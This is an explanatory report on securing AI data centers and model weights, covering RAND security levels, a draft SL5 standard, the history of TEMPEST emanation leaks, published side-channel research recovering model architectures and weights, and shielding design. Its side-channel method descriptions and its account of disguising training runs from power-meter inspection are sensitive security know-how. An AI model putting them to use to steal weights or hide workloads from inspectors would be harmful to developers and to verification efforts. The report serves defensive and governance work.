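# Data-center security built in during design and construction, or added afterward

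## Data centers, model weights and the stages at which security is decided

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the computers on which companies train and run large AI models. The owner has to protect the computers and the information in them against theft, spying and sabotage. Some protections cost about as much to add in the tenth year as in the first. For example, a company can hire more guards or tighten its password rules at any time. Other protections depend on the land, the floor slab, the walls, the people who built them or the origin of the equipment, and these may be slow, expensive or impossible to add once the building is open. Adding a protection to a facility that is already built or running is called a retrofit.

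### The building and the machines

Accelerators, processors that carry out very many calculations at once, do the computing. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analysis of AI spending, describes a current NVIDIA system that packs 72 of them into one rack, a steel cabinet taller than a person. Racks stand in rows in large rooms called data halls, and high-speed cables connect the racks to one another and link the halls. The chips give off so much heat that pumps have to carry it away in liquid. The site also needs its own transformers, switchgear (the equipment that routes and cuts off heavy current) and backup power supplies, and sometimes its own power plant. The shell around the equipment consists of the foundations, slab, frame, outer walls and roof.

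The servers in a data center cost more than the building. Lee and Greenbaum assume that the data center costs $15 million per megawatt, and that each accelerator, with its share of the server, costs about $80,500 and uses 3,000 watts. One megawatt then powers about 333 accelerators, which cost about $27 million with their servers.

They also wear out or become outdated much sooner. In an April 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the useful life of a data center at thirty years or more and that of chips, servers and networking gear at five to six. Lee and Greenbaum give roughly 20 years for the building, the period over which companies usually write off its cost, and four to six for the chips. Fortune (2026) suggested that chips may last as little as three years. These are accountants' and investors' estimates, but they imply that one building will hold between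 three and ten generations of chips. Protections inside chips or servers can therefore be improved every few years, while those under the building's slab can be installed only once, during construction.

Lee and Greenbaum report that developers now find that data centers designed less than two years ago lack enough power and cooling for the next chips. An owner who has to replace the cooling anyway could do security work during the same closure, or could move the most valuable models to a newer building and use the old one for less important work. Both possibilities weaken the case for building in all the security at the start, though neither changes what is under the old building's floor.

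### Why states want the weights

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a report on securing weights from which most later work on the subject borrows its terms, describes how much less a thief would spend to run a stolen model than its developer spent to train it. Training GPT-4 took thousands of years of computing time on graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator) and a reported $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs computing power, which was then estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

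In a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare model weights with research ideas as targets for theft. They point out that a thief with a weight file can use the model at once, while a thief with a training method still needs the chips, data and engineers to apply it. They also estimate that training compute is growing roughly fivefold a year, so the gap between the cost of making a leading model and the cost of stealing one has probably widened since 2024.

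Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, argued that a state may turn from theft to sabotage if its models are already as good as its rival's, especially once AI systems do much of the research into better AI. A short delay at that point might be impossible to make up. She also noted that someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety training.

The size of model weights favors the defender. The files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize one or pass it on in conversation, as Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich observe in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A thief has to move the data out of a particular building over a network, on a drive, or through some channel the defenders overlooked. A spy may also go after the much smaller encryption keys that unlock the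 weights. IAPS lists these keys among the secrets that attackers can infer by measuring electromagnetic or power emissions from the hardware. The building's walls, its wiring and the distance to the fence all affect how easily attackers can take those measurements.

### Five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and defined a security level to match each class. The budget for each class, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, is for a single operation.

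- Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs: roughly one person with some professional knowledge, several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 should stop professionals on the lookout for easy targets: one capable hacker, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders: ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee who already has access.
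- SL4 should stop the routine operations of the leading state agencies: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year.
- SL5 should stop the few operations that the most capable states care about most: 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, and infrastructure that the state has built up over decades.

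RAND is cautious about its top two security levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, and that someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The more than thirty experts it interviewed broadly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could much hinder a state's top-priority operation. Thiergart's personal guess in May 2025 was that most leading AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3.

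The building matters more at each higher security level. For SL1, RAND accepts a cloud provider's ordinary data center. SL4 requires companies to rely on hardware instead of software at critical points, which may change how they set up a data center. SL5 means "rethinking how data centers are built," and RAND warns that some of the work may take years. A company can't make up for a weak building with strong software, because RAND counts 38 ways to steal weights, including break-ins, tampered equipment and leaked emissions, and several of these work independently of the rest.

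### A first draft of rules for SL5

RAND described what SL5 would take but did not write a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, has begun writing one. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a plan to cover cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security together, with participants from AI companies, data-center operators, chip suppliers and the national security world.

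*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. Its goal is for AI infrastructure to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and for companies to be able to switch to that level of security within six months of deciding to. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Because the date is near, this version covers only measures that need years of preparation (construction, hardware purchases and building a capable organization) and leaves most security measures for later versions. The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalog can see what SL5 would add. For buildings, it borrows from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for the most sensitive intelligence,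 and places every system with network access to protected information inside hardened areas called Red Zones.

The draft is not binding. Its acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, a deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with a note that being named does not imply agreement. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. It also suggests that ICD 705 may need an update or a supplement for AI data centers.

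### From site to operation

A data center goes through seven stages, though on a large campus one building may be running while the site for the next is still being excavated.

A developer first chooses a site based on land, power, fiber and permits. The wait for a grid connection alone can determine the choice. Buying the site fixes its neighbors, its roads and the distance between the public and the building. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want builders to consider layers of protection when they choose a site and lay out the building, so that guards detect intruders well before the Red Zone.

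During design, engineers decide which rooms adjoin, where power and coolant enter, and how much weight the floor can carry. They used to plan computing, networking, cooling and power more or less as separate layers, but Lee and Greenbaum report that engineers now design them as one system. This probably makes late changes harder, because adding a filter to the power supply or thickening a wall affects everything planned around it.

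Companies order transformers, switchgear, turbines and cooling equipment while they are still designing the data center, because these take so long to arrive. Amazon pays for land, buildings and equipment six to 24 months before it starts billing customers for them. The orders determine who makes each component, who handles it in transit, and what records come with it. Companies need to ask for new security features in accelerators even earlier, because chip makers take years to develop them. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to press for these features while the maker is still working out the chip's architecture.

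Crews then pour the foundations and slab and raise the frame, walls and roof. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone have to form an enclosure without gaps, and builders can reach all six sides only for a short time.

During fit-out, electricians, pipefitters and cabling crews work throughout the shell, and installers bring in doors, alarms and finally racks. Every duct and cable that crosses a Red Zone's boundary needs a hole, which somebody has to seal without weakening the enclosure. Commissioning follows, and it is the last chance to test the rooms before they hold anything valuable. Engineers run the plant under load, force failures to see whether the backups start, and fix any problems they find.

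Operation is by far the longest stage. Staff keep the plant running, guards watch it, contractors come and go, and every few years the owner replaces the chips.

### What the argument for early security claims

IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and that doing so is "sometimes necessary." Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, who drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, define data center security by the decisions made in planning, constructing and operating the facility. They doubt that the market will get those decisions right. Some of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and on the country, so a private firm will tend to spend too little on security.

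Thiergart and colleagues make a different claim, that companies cannot retrofit the long-lead measures on short notice once the need becomes urgent. This doesn't mean that any retrofit is impossible. With four years' warning and an empty building, a company might manage most of the list. IAPS's "sometimes necessary" is a stronger claim, because it implies that at least some protections cannot be added later at all. IAPS's claim about cost is the mildest of the three. An owner could accept it and still choose to wait, reasoning that paying more later for a few buildings would cost less than paying now for all of them.

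One reason to wait is that a company that builds to version 0.1 of a standard may find that version 1.0 has different requirements. Another is that not every data center will hold weights valuable enough to justify a billion-dollar operation to steal them. The main reason to act early is the pace of construction. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, companies spend $765 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, and by Jassy's estimate the building shells bought that year will still be in use in the 2050s. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has called through the think tank IFP for action within two to three years in five areas, including facilities. RAND's own advice falls between the two positions. It recommends finishing each security level before starting the next, but beginning the slow items of the higher levels in parallel.

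### Three reasons a protection may be hard to add

Whether IAPS is right depends on the protection and on what would stop an owner from adding it late. There are three possible obstacles, and more than one may apply to the same protection.

The building's structure may obstruct security measures added later. A continuous barrier beneath a data hall is simple to lay before the slab is poured but very awkward to lay afterward, when workers would have to lift the floor and everything standing on it. This obstacle exists as soon as the concrete sets, even if the building never opens, and its size depends on how much the owner would have to demolish.

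Adding security later can also be difficult because the work would stop operations. Even if the walls are accessible and the job is straightforward, it can involve dust, welding, power cuts or strangers in a hall full of running machines. Lee and Greenbaum give the example of a $50,000 accelerator that loses $10,000 of its value each year. At that rate, 100,000 chips would lose about $83 million in value during a month's closure, not counting the lost work. This obstacle arises once the data center is operating and shrinks whenever the owner has to empty the hall for another reason, such as a change of chips.

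Finally, nobody may be able to verify afterward what was done during construction. A worker could have hidden a listening device in a wall, or somebody could have tampered with a cable or pump before it reached the site, a kind of attack that IAPS thinks defenders neglect. A search that finds nothing does not rule out either. This problem begins earlier than the others, with the first unsupervised crew or the first shipment without a record. With enough money and a long enough closure, an owner can open a wall or get into a running hall, but cannot recover a record that nobody kept. The owner then has to replace the doubtful part, test it as far as tests allow, or accept the uncertainty.

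## How computing equipment leaks information through its emissions

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and some of them do not require the thief to log in to anything. A running computer emits faint radio waves and sound, and the current it draws fluctuates. If these signals vary with the data the machine is handling, a spy who measures them can learn something about the data. Engineers call such signals compromising emanations, and an attack that uses them is a side-channel attack.

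Published experiments suggest that a spy several meters away can learn what kind of work a graphics chip is doing, and sometimes the design of the AI model it runs. Researchers have also recovered model weights, but only from small chips and small models, and nearly always with a sensor right next to the chip. An encryption key is a more realistic target, because it is billions of times smaller than a large model's weight file.

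### Why a working computer gives off signals

A chip contains billions of tiny switches. Each time a switch flips between 0 and 1, a little electric charge moves, and the changing current produces a changing electromagnetic field. Part of that field travels away as radio waves. The changing current also changes the load on the power supply, which makes coils in the power circuits vibrate slightly and produce sound.

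The signal depends on the data because the data determines how many switches flip. Replacing the byte 00000000 with 11111111 flips eight bits, while replacing it with 00000001 flips only one and uses slightly less energy. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this difference to recover a model's weights, with a method other researchers had developed in the 1990s to extract keys from smart cards. They ran the model on known inputs and recorded the chip's emissions each time. For every value a weight might have, they calculated how many bits would have flipped on each input, then checked which value's predicted counts rose and fell with the recordings. A one-byte weight has only 256 possible values, so the right one stands out after enough recordings.

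Signals detailed enough to reveal which numbers a chip is multiplying are weak. Other parts of a computer emit much stronger signals, especially those that switch at a steady rhythm, such as voltage regulators and the clock that times the memory. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Graphics Peeping Unit* that these signals can travel several meters, and that the activity of nearby circuits alters them, much as a voice alters a radio station's carrier wave. In tests on six consumer graphics cards, they easily picked up the memory clock's emissions but could hardly find those of the processor's own clock. But the memory clock mainly revealed when the card sped up or slowed down. A distant listener therefore tends to learn how busy a chip is and in what pattern, and has to come much closer to learn which numbers it is multiplying.

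### Through the air and along the wires

Emissions leave a building in two ways. Radiated signals travel through the air and the walls. Conducted signals travel along metal when a machine's emissions induce a small current in a nearby power line, telephone line or water pipe, which carries it out of the room. In *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article for a classified journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), Jeffrey Friedman wrote that signals from the cipher machines and teletypes of the time could in some cases radiate for half a mile or more, and could follow a conductor for a mile or more. The agency partly released the article in 2007.

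Computing equipment can change the load on its own power line, so someone outside the room can follow its activity from the line's voltage. Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, lists seven recognized forms of leakage: radio waves, conduction, magnetic fields, power-line changes, sound, ground vibration and light.

Conducted and radiated leaks have different remedies. A filter can block a conducted signal where the line leaves the room, and an electrician can often add one later. Radiated signals leave in every direction, so protecting against them takes an enclosure on all sides or a lot of empty land. An AI data center needs both kinds of protection, since thick power feeds, coolant pipes and network cables run through its walls.

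### Wartime discovery and the first failed retrofit

The US military learned by accident that its encryption equipment could leak messages. In 1943 a Bell Laboratories researcher was testing a machine that encrypted teletype messages for the Army and Navy when an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine advanced a step. The researcher found that the spikes revealed the unencrypted message.

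The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the emissions in the field. To test this, Bell engineers set up their equipment on Varick Street in New York, roughly 80 feet from an Army cipher office on the opposite side of the road. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell then proposed shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, or masking its signals with others. Its engineers built a version with shielding and filters, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the machine had to be almost completely enclosed, which trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and kept operators away from the controls. The Army had also hoped to send a kit to the field, but it would have had to ship its machines back for rebuilding. Instead it told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across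 around each communications center. After the war most of the people involved went home, and the military forgot the problem.

The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when its staff read plain text from the same type of machine about a quarter of a mile down a signal line. Engineers immediately fitted filters, which worked fairly well on the conducted signals, but the radio waves continued. To deal with those, the NSA's predecessor told its stations to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once so that the signals were hard to separate, or obtain a waiver. Friedman conceded that 200 feet was arbitrary, the largest zone the agency thought most stations could maintain.

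The NSA then tested every other cipher machine it had, and all of them radiated. It also found that ordinary microphones, probably planted to overhear conversations, could record the sound of a machine well enough for an analyst to recover the text. The microphones had to be in the same room as the machine, because even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled the recording. In 1964 Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, along with a large metal grid in the cement of the ceiling above the communications area, with a wire leading away from it. Friedman did not say what the grid was for, but somebody presumably put it there while the ceiling was being built.

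This field, known by the cover name TEMPEST, remained largely a government matter until 1985, when Wim van Eck published *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units: An Eavesdropping Risk?* in *Computers & Security*. The paper showed that an eavesdropper with ordinary equipment could reconstruct the picture on a screen from its radio emissions. The attack still works on some screens. *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?* (2026), a study prompted by Brazil's voting machines, reports using a software-controlled radio to reconstruct a monitor's image through a masonry wall, though success depended strongly on how close the radio was.

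### Reading a model's design

Most side-channel studies of AI chips aim to recover a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Each layer makes the chip work differently, which leaves a detectable pattern. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used a magnetic sensor to follow a network's steps as it ran on a GPU, and worked out much of its structure. *Energon* (2025) used a GPU's power draw and temperature to identify a model's family, with 95% accuracy for language models and about 91% for image models.

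In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues recovered the settings of a model's layers with 99.91% accuracy from a Google Edge TPU, a small accelerator for cameras and similar devices. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip for the spot with the strongest signal and held a probe there. The method worked on models they had not studied beforehand, but it did not recover the weights.

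Attackers can steal information this way from several meters away, even through walls. Zhan and colleagues used a simple antenna and an inexpensive radio to identify which web page a person had opened, with up to 93.2% accuracy from six meters away, and they detected signals through thick walls. They reported the problem to AMD, which replied that it had found no effective fix, and to NVIDIA, which said it would take the findings into account in future designs. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, applied a similar approach to AI models and extracted complete architectures from several meters away, even through walls. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that they identified layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy.

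A model's architecture has some value to a rival, and RAND notes that a thief with stolen weights also needs it. The architecture alone is not enough to run the model.

### Recovering the weights

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, with full physical access and a probe close to the chip. On the older board, recording took ten days and aligning the recordings took another day or two. On the newer one, each step took about a day. They then recovered one weight every five or six minutes.

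*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier work, made the attack much more efficient. The researchers modeled the combined energy use of the 32 threads that a GPU runs together, instead of a single thread as before. This cut the recordings they needed from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer, and they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer test network. They again attacked a Jetson, but this time targeted the specialized matrix units that large language models rely on.

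They also tried the attack from farther away, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 consumer graphics card running a small language model with about a billion weights. They placed an antenna 25 centimeters from the chip, and then a meter away behind a sheet of glass. They assumed that they already knew seven of a group of eight weights, which made the task much easier, and had only to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings from a meter away, the correct value ranked first in one of three tests, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They call exploiting such leakage at a distance "not yet practical" and note that metal shielding would stop it.

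### Data-center accelerators

Few researchers have published measurements of the chips that AI companies use for training, and most who have wanted to help inspectors. A treaty that limited AI training would need a way to check what a data center is computing without trusting its owner. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU. They recorded five-second samples while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It could identify training mainly from the moment in each cycle when the chip updates the model's weights.

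Most of the useful signal was below about 20 kilohertz, and keeping only one in every 256 readings made little difference to the results. A filter that blocks only radio frequencies would therefore leave this signal on the power line.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200. Kimpson's software learned only the patterns of permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. When training ran in short bursts between other tasks, the software caught all 188, with a typical delay of three seconds. Neither study recovered weights, and both used a sensor attached to the monitored GPU's cable.

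### The power signal of a whole building

A spy may be able to learn something from the electricity supply without entering the site. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, computing at high power and then exchanging results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. The facility's total demand rises and falls with them. Demand can also change more abruptly, dropping from near full load toward 20–25% within seconds and recovering just as fast, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power industry's problems with such sites.

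In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to find the one-second cycle of AI training in a building's power-meter readings, even when the cycle's speed drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate and a meter that took only two readings a second. An operator could hide training by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The strongest version of this evasion hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of runs. In small-scale tests, it also required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. The main weakness is that all the power data came from a model of a data center, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real one. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off a false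 alarm.

A rival state could learn from such a measurement whether a company is training a large model and roughly when the run will end. This would be useful to a saboteur if Thiergart is right that states may turn to sabotage when delay matters most. Shielded walls would not prevent the measurement, because the building has to draw its power through a cable. The owner would have to smooth the power demand, for instance with batteries.

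### One chip among thousands

Most differences between a full data hall and a laboratory bench favor the defender. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who attacked the same kind of Google chip as Kurian and colleagues, say in *Leaking at the Edge* that easy physical access to small devices allows attacks that are not feasible in data centers. A spy in a data center would have to get past the guards and then pick out the target's signal among thousands of machines radiating on similar frequencies.

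This crowding can make a spy's job much harder. Suppose an antenna picks up 10,000 accelerators equally well, each doing unrelated work. The sum of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of their number, so the combined noise is about 100 times as large as one chip's signal. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of recordings, so the spy would need roughly 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as many recordings as on a quiet bench. For the RTX 4090 experiment, that would mean 20 billion recordings instead of two million to find one weight among eight.

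The calculation no longer holds if the sensor is much closer to one chip than to the rest. A device hidden in a server's power supply would sit almost where Gargiulo and Kulp's clamp did, and could stay there for months. Crowding also doesn't hide what the chips do together. When 10,000 accelerators train in step, their power swings add up to 10,000 times one chip's swing, instead of the 100 times expected if they varied independently, which is why the rhythm of a training run may be visible at the building's meter.

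### A weight file compared with a key

The time needed for analysis depends heavily on the size of the target. In the Jetson experiments, analysis took five minutes per weight. At that rate, analyzing the trillion one-byte weights in a one-terabyte file one after another would take about 9.5 million years. A common type of encryption key is 32 bytes long, and analyzing it would take 160 minutes if each byte took as long as a weight.

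Both figures are rough. The first overstates the difficulty in one respect because, as Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues point out, many computers can share the analysis. With a million computers it would take about nine and a half years, and a state could shorten that by using more. Collecting the signals is probably harder, since a large model is usually spread over several accelerators and the spy would need clean recordings from each. The figure for the key is only an analogy, because chips perform encryption differently from the multiplications in a neural network. But the weight file is about 31 billion times as large as the key, and speeding up both attacks equally would not change the ratio between the times they take.

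A model is much easier to steal if it was made by low-rank adaptation from one the thief already has. This method, which developers often use, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, so the thief needs only the extra ones. This applies to many companies that build on freely available models, and could apply to a leading developer if a rival had stolen an earlier version of its model.

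A stolen key is useful only if the thief also copies the encrypted file by some other route. The key turns that otherwise useless copy into a working model, and the owner may not notice the theft because listening to emissions changes nothing in the system. None of the researchers who studied data-center GPUs tried to recover a key from one. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues cite earlier attacks on other chips running AES, the most widely used encryption standard, in which the antenna was not right beside the chip. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. It adds that the hardware is hard for independent researchers to study because its designs are secret, so the lack of published attacks is only weak evidence of safety.

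For now, chip makers leave much of the defense to whoever owns the building. When Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA acknowledged it and advised customers to prevent physical access to the devices. The most widely used data-center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified facilities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's survey *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). ICD 705, which Thiergart and colleagues drew on for their SL5 draft, does include TEMPEST countermeasures.

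## How shielding works and when it has to be installed

A metal enclosure keeps a computer's radio emissions from getting out, and it can surround a rack, a room or a whole building. Metal thinner than kitchen foil can stop the highest frequencies, so how well the enclosure works depends mostly on its joints, its doors and the holes for power, air, coolant and data. It also depends on the floor, which has to be part of the enclosure and is easy to reach only before anything stands on it.

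### What 100 decibels means

Engineers rate an enclosure by its shielding effectiveness (SE), which compares the field at one spot without the shield and with it:

SE = 20 × log₁₀ (field without the shield ÷ field with the shield)

Shielding is measured in decibels (dB). Every 20 dB weakens the field tenfold, so 40 dB leaves a hundredth of it and 100 dB leaves a hundred-thousandth.

Distance also weakens a signal. Far from the source, the field halves whenever the distance doubles, so 100 dB of shielding weakens a signal as much as moving the receiver 100,000 times farther away. By this rule, a receiver that picked up one of Friedman's cipher machines from half a mile away would have to be within about eight millimeters of it if the machine had a 100 dB shield. The rule breaks down that close to the source, so the figure only illustrates the scale of the effect.

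A spy can make up for a weak signal by averaging many recordings, but the number needed grows with the square of the weakening. Shielding of 100 dB makes the signal 100,000 times weaker, so the spy needs 10 billion times as many recordings. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues used two million recordings from a meter away to search for a single weight. At a million recordings a second, the same search would take more than 600 years behind 100 dB of shielding and a little over two days behind 50 dB. Both figures assume that the noise comes from outside the shield or from the spy's own receiver, because a shield weakens noise from neighboring machines inside it as much as it weakens the signal.

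Two government documents give typical targets. NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually called 94-106, covers frequencies from 1 kilohertz (kHz, a thousand cycles a second) to 10 gigahertz (GHz, a billion cycles a second). In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a trade-press guide, gives 94-106's highest requirement as 100 dB at 10 GHz. The *Criteria for the Design, Fabrication, Supply, Installation and Acceptance Testing* (1999), from Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, also requires 100 dB at 10 GHz, but only 55 dB against magnetic fields at 10 kHz.

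### Thin metal and small gaps

Metal reflects most of a radio wave that hits it, and the rest dies away inside. The skin depth is the distance in which the field inside the metal falls to about 37% of its strength:

skin depth = √(ρ ÷ (π × f × μ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, f the frequency and μ the magnetic permeability. For copper at 10 GHz, the skin depth is about 0.7 micrometers. Each skin depth of metal weakens the signal by 8.7 dB, so about 8 micrometers of copper, half the thickness of kitchen foil, provides 100 dB of shielding through absorption alone.

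Low frequencies are harder to block. At 10 kHz, the skin depth of copper is a thousand times greater than at 10 GHz, and 100 dB of absorption would take about 8 millimeters of copper. The lower Canadian target at 10 kHz reflects this difficulty. Steel has a shorter skin depth at low frequencies because it is magnetic, which is one reason to build shielded rooms from it. Low-frequency magnetic fields also fade quickly with distance, so an owner who controls the ground around the building can tolerate some leakage.

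A gap undoes much of this, because it acts like an antenna cut into the metal. Its length matters much more than its width, so a crack too thin for a sheet of paper can leak badly. For a single slot in a thin sheet, engineers use a rule of thumb:

SE ≈ 20 × log₁₀ (wavelength ÷ (2 × slot length))

A 10 GHz wave is 30 millimeters long. Dividing that by twice the length of a 1.5-millimeter slot gives 30 ÷ 3 = 10, or 20 dB of shielding, however thick the surrounding copper is. A 15-millimeter slot gives no protection. Keeping 100 dB would require a slot shorter than 0.15 micrometers, which is less than the skin depth. At 100 megahertz (MHz, a million cycles a second), where the waves are a hundred times longer, the same 1.5-millimeter slot gives 60 dB, so a room can pass a low-frequency test and fail badly at 10 GHz.

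Builders can't fit sheet metal together to within a fraction of a micrometer, so they weld the seams along their whole length or clamp the panels tightly enough that the metal touches everywhere along the joint. They also overlap the edges, because a wave weakens more in a deep, narrow joint than in a hole through a thin sheet.

The floor and ceiling need the same shielding as the walls. If one side is unshielded, waves escape through it and reflect off ducts, roof decks and nearby buildings, so the quality of the shielding on the other five sides hardly matters.

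The total length of the seams grows quickly with the size of the enclosure. A data hall 100 meters long, 30 wide and 6 high has about 7,600 square meters of walls, floor and ceiling. With the standard panels in the Canadian criteria, 1.2 by 2.4 meters, builders would have to close about 9.5 kilometers of seams. A steel shell 100 meters long also grows by about 24 millimeters when it warms by 20°C, and the seams have to tolerate that movement. The US military's guide specification for welded shields, NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), is for buildings that have to withstand the pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. It does not cover the expansion joints that large enclosures may need, and it tells designers of larger enclosures to consult a Navy engineering office before they begin.

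### Doors, power, air and data

The edge of a door forms a long slot in the shield, and the door opens and closes all day. The Communications Security Establishment requires one or two rings of springy beryllium-copper fingers around the edge, which press against the frame when the door shuts, and a latch that grips at two or more points. Staff have to inspect and clean the fingers every month. An open door leaves a hole of several square meters, so the agency recommends a shielded vestibule for busy entrances, such as those with more than ten openings an hour. The vestibule has two interlocked doors, only one of which can open at a time. Thiergart and colleagues call for a vestibule at every Red Zone entrance for a different reason, to stop intruders from following staff in. One vestibule could serve both purposes if the owner orders shielded doors and extends the shield around it.

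Power cables need filters that let through the slow alternation of the electricity supply and block faster signals. The NSA requires 100 dB of blocking from 1 kHz up to 10 GHz, while the Canadian requirement begins at 14 kHz. The difference matters for AI chips, because a filter that met only the Canadian requirement could let through most of the low-frequency signal that Gargiulo and Kulp used.

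Filters of this kind cannot hide the rhythm of a training run, because they have to pass the supply's 50 or 60 cycles per second and so also pass a slower cycle that repeats once a second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also ask for dedicated power conditioning to prevent power-line analysis, but they do not describe how it should work.

AI halls also need very large power filters because they use so much power. One megawatt at 480 volts takes about 1,200 amperes in each of three conductors, and by Lee and Greenbaum's figures a hall of 300 of the newest racks would use about 65 megawatts. The NSA limits the voltage drop across a filter to 2%, and the filter's case must warm by no more than 25°C in a ten-hour test at full load. The filters take up wall space on the boundary and need cooling, so designers have to reserve room for them.

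Air can pass through the shield in narrow metal tubes. A tube carries radio waves well only above a cutoff frequency, which depends on its width. Below the cutoff, the tube reflects the wave back toward its source, as Electronic Design's *Shielding* explains, so a hole can exist without breaking the shield. Engineers call such a tube a waveguide below cutoff. For a round tube full of air:

cutoff frequency in GHz ≈ 176 ÷ (diameter in millimeters)

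SE ≈ 32 × (length ÷ diameter), in dB, well below the cutoff

By the slot rule, a hole 3 millimeters wide in a thin sheet provides about 14 dB of shielding at 10 GHz. The cutoff for that width is about 59 GHz, so the same hole through 10 millimeters of metal provides about 105 dB. Shielded air vents use this effect in a honeycomb of small metal cells, often five times as deep as they are wide, which leaves a margin for leakage through many cells side by side. The honeycomb resists airflow, and the Canadian criteria limit the pressure drop across it. Trapped heat was a drawback of Bell's enclosed cipher machine, and it is a much bigger problem for a rack that gives off as much heat as dozens of houses.

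Data can cross the shield on optical fiber, which contains no metal and passes through a narrow tube in the same way. Copper cable is unsuitable because a wire down the middle turns the tube into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff and carries every frequency. Even a steel strand added to strengthen a fiber cable has this effect. Glass and plastic also lower the tube's cutoff, so the choice of cable jacket can determine whether a room passes its test at 10 GHz.

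### Coolant pipes

Water is a particular problem for AI data centers, which depend on liquid cooling more than the secure rooms of the 1990s did. At the lower microwave frequencies, radio waves are about one-ninth as long in water as in air, so a water-filled pipe behaves like an air-filled pipe about nine times as wide. *Waveguide Feed-through (Pipe Penetrations)*, a table from the supplier MDL Technologies, gives cutoffs of 6.9 GHz for a one-inch air-filled pipe and 1.7 GHz for a four-inch one. Filling the pipes with water lowers the cutoffs to about 0.8 and 0.2 GHz.

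AI halls need wide cooling pipes. Removing one megawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 liters a second, which requires a pipe about 12 centimeters across if the water flows at two meters a second. A water-filled tube could be no more than about 2 millimeters wide to keep its cutoff frequency above 10 GHz, and pumping a hall's coolant through tubes that narrow would take very high pressure.

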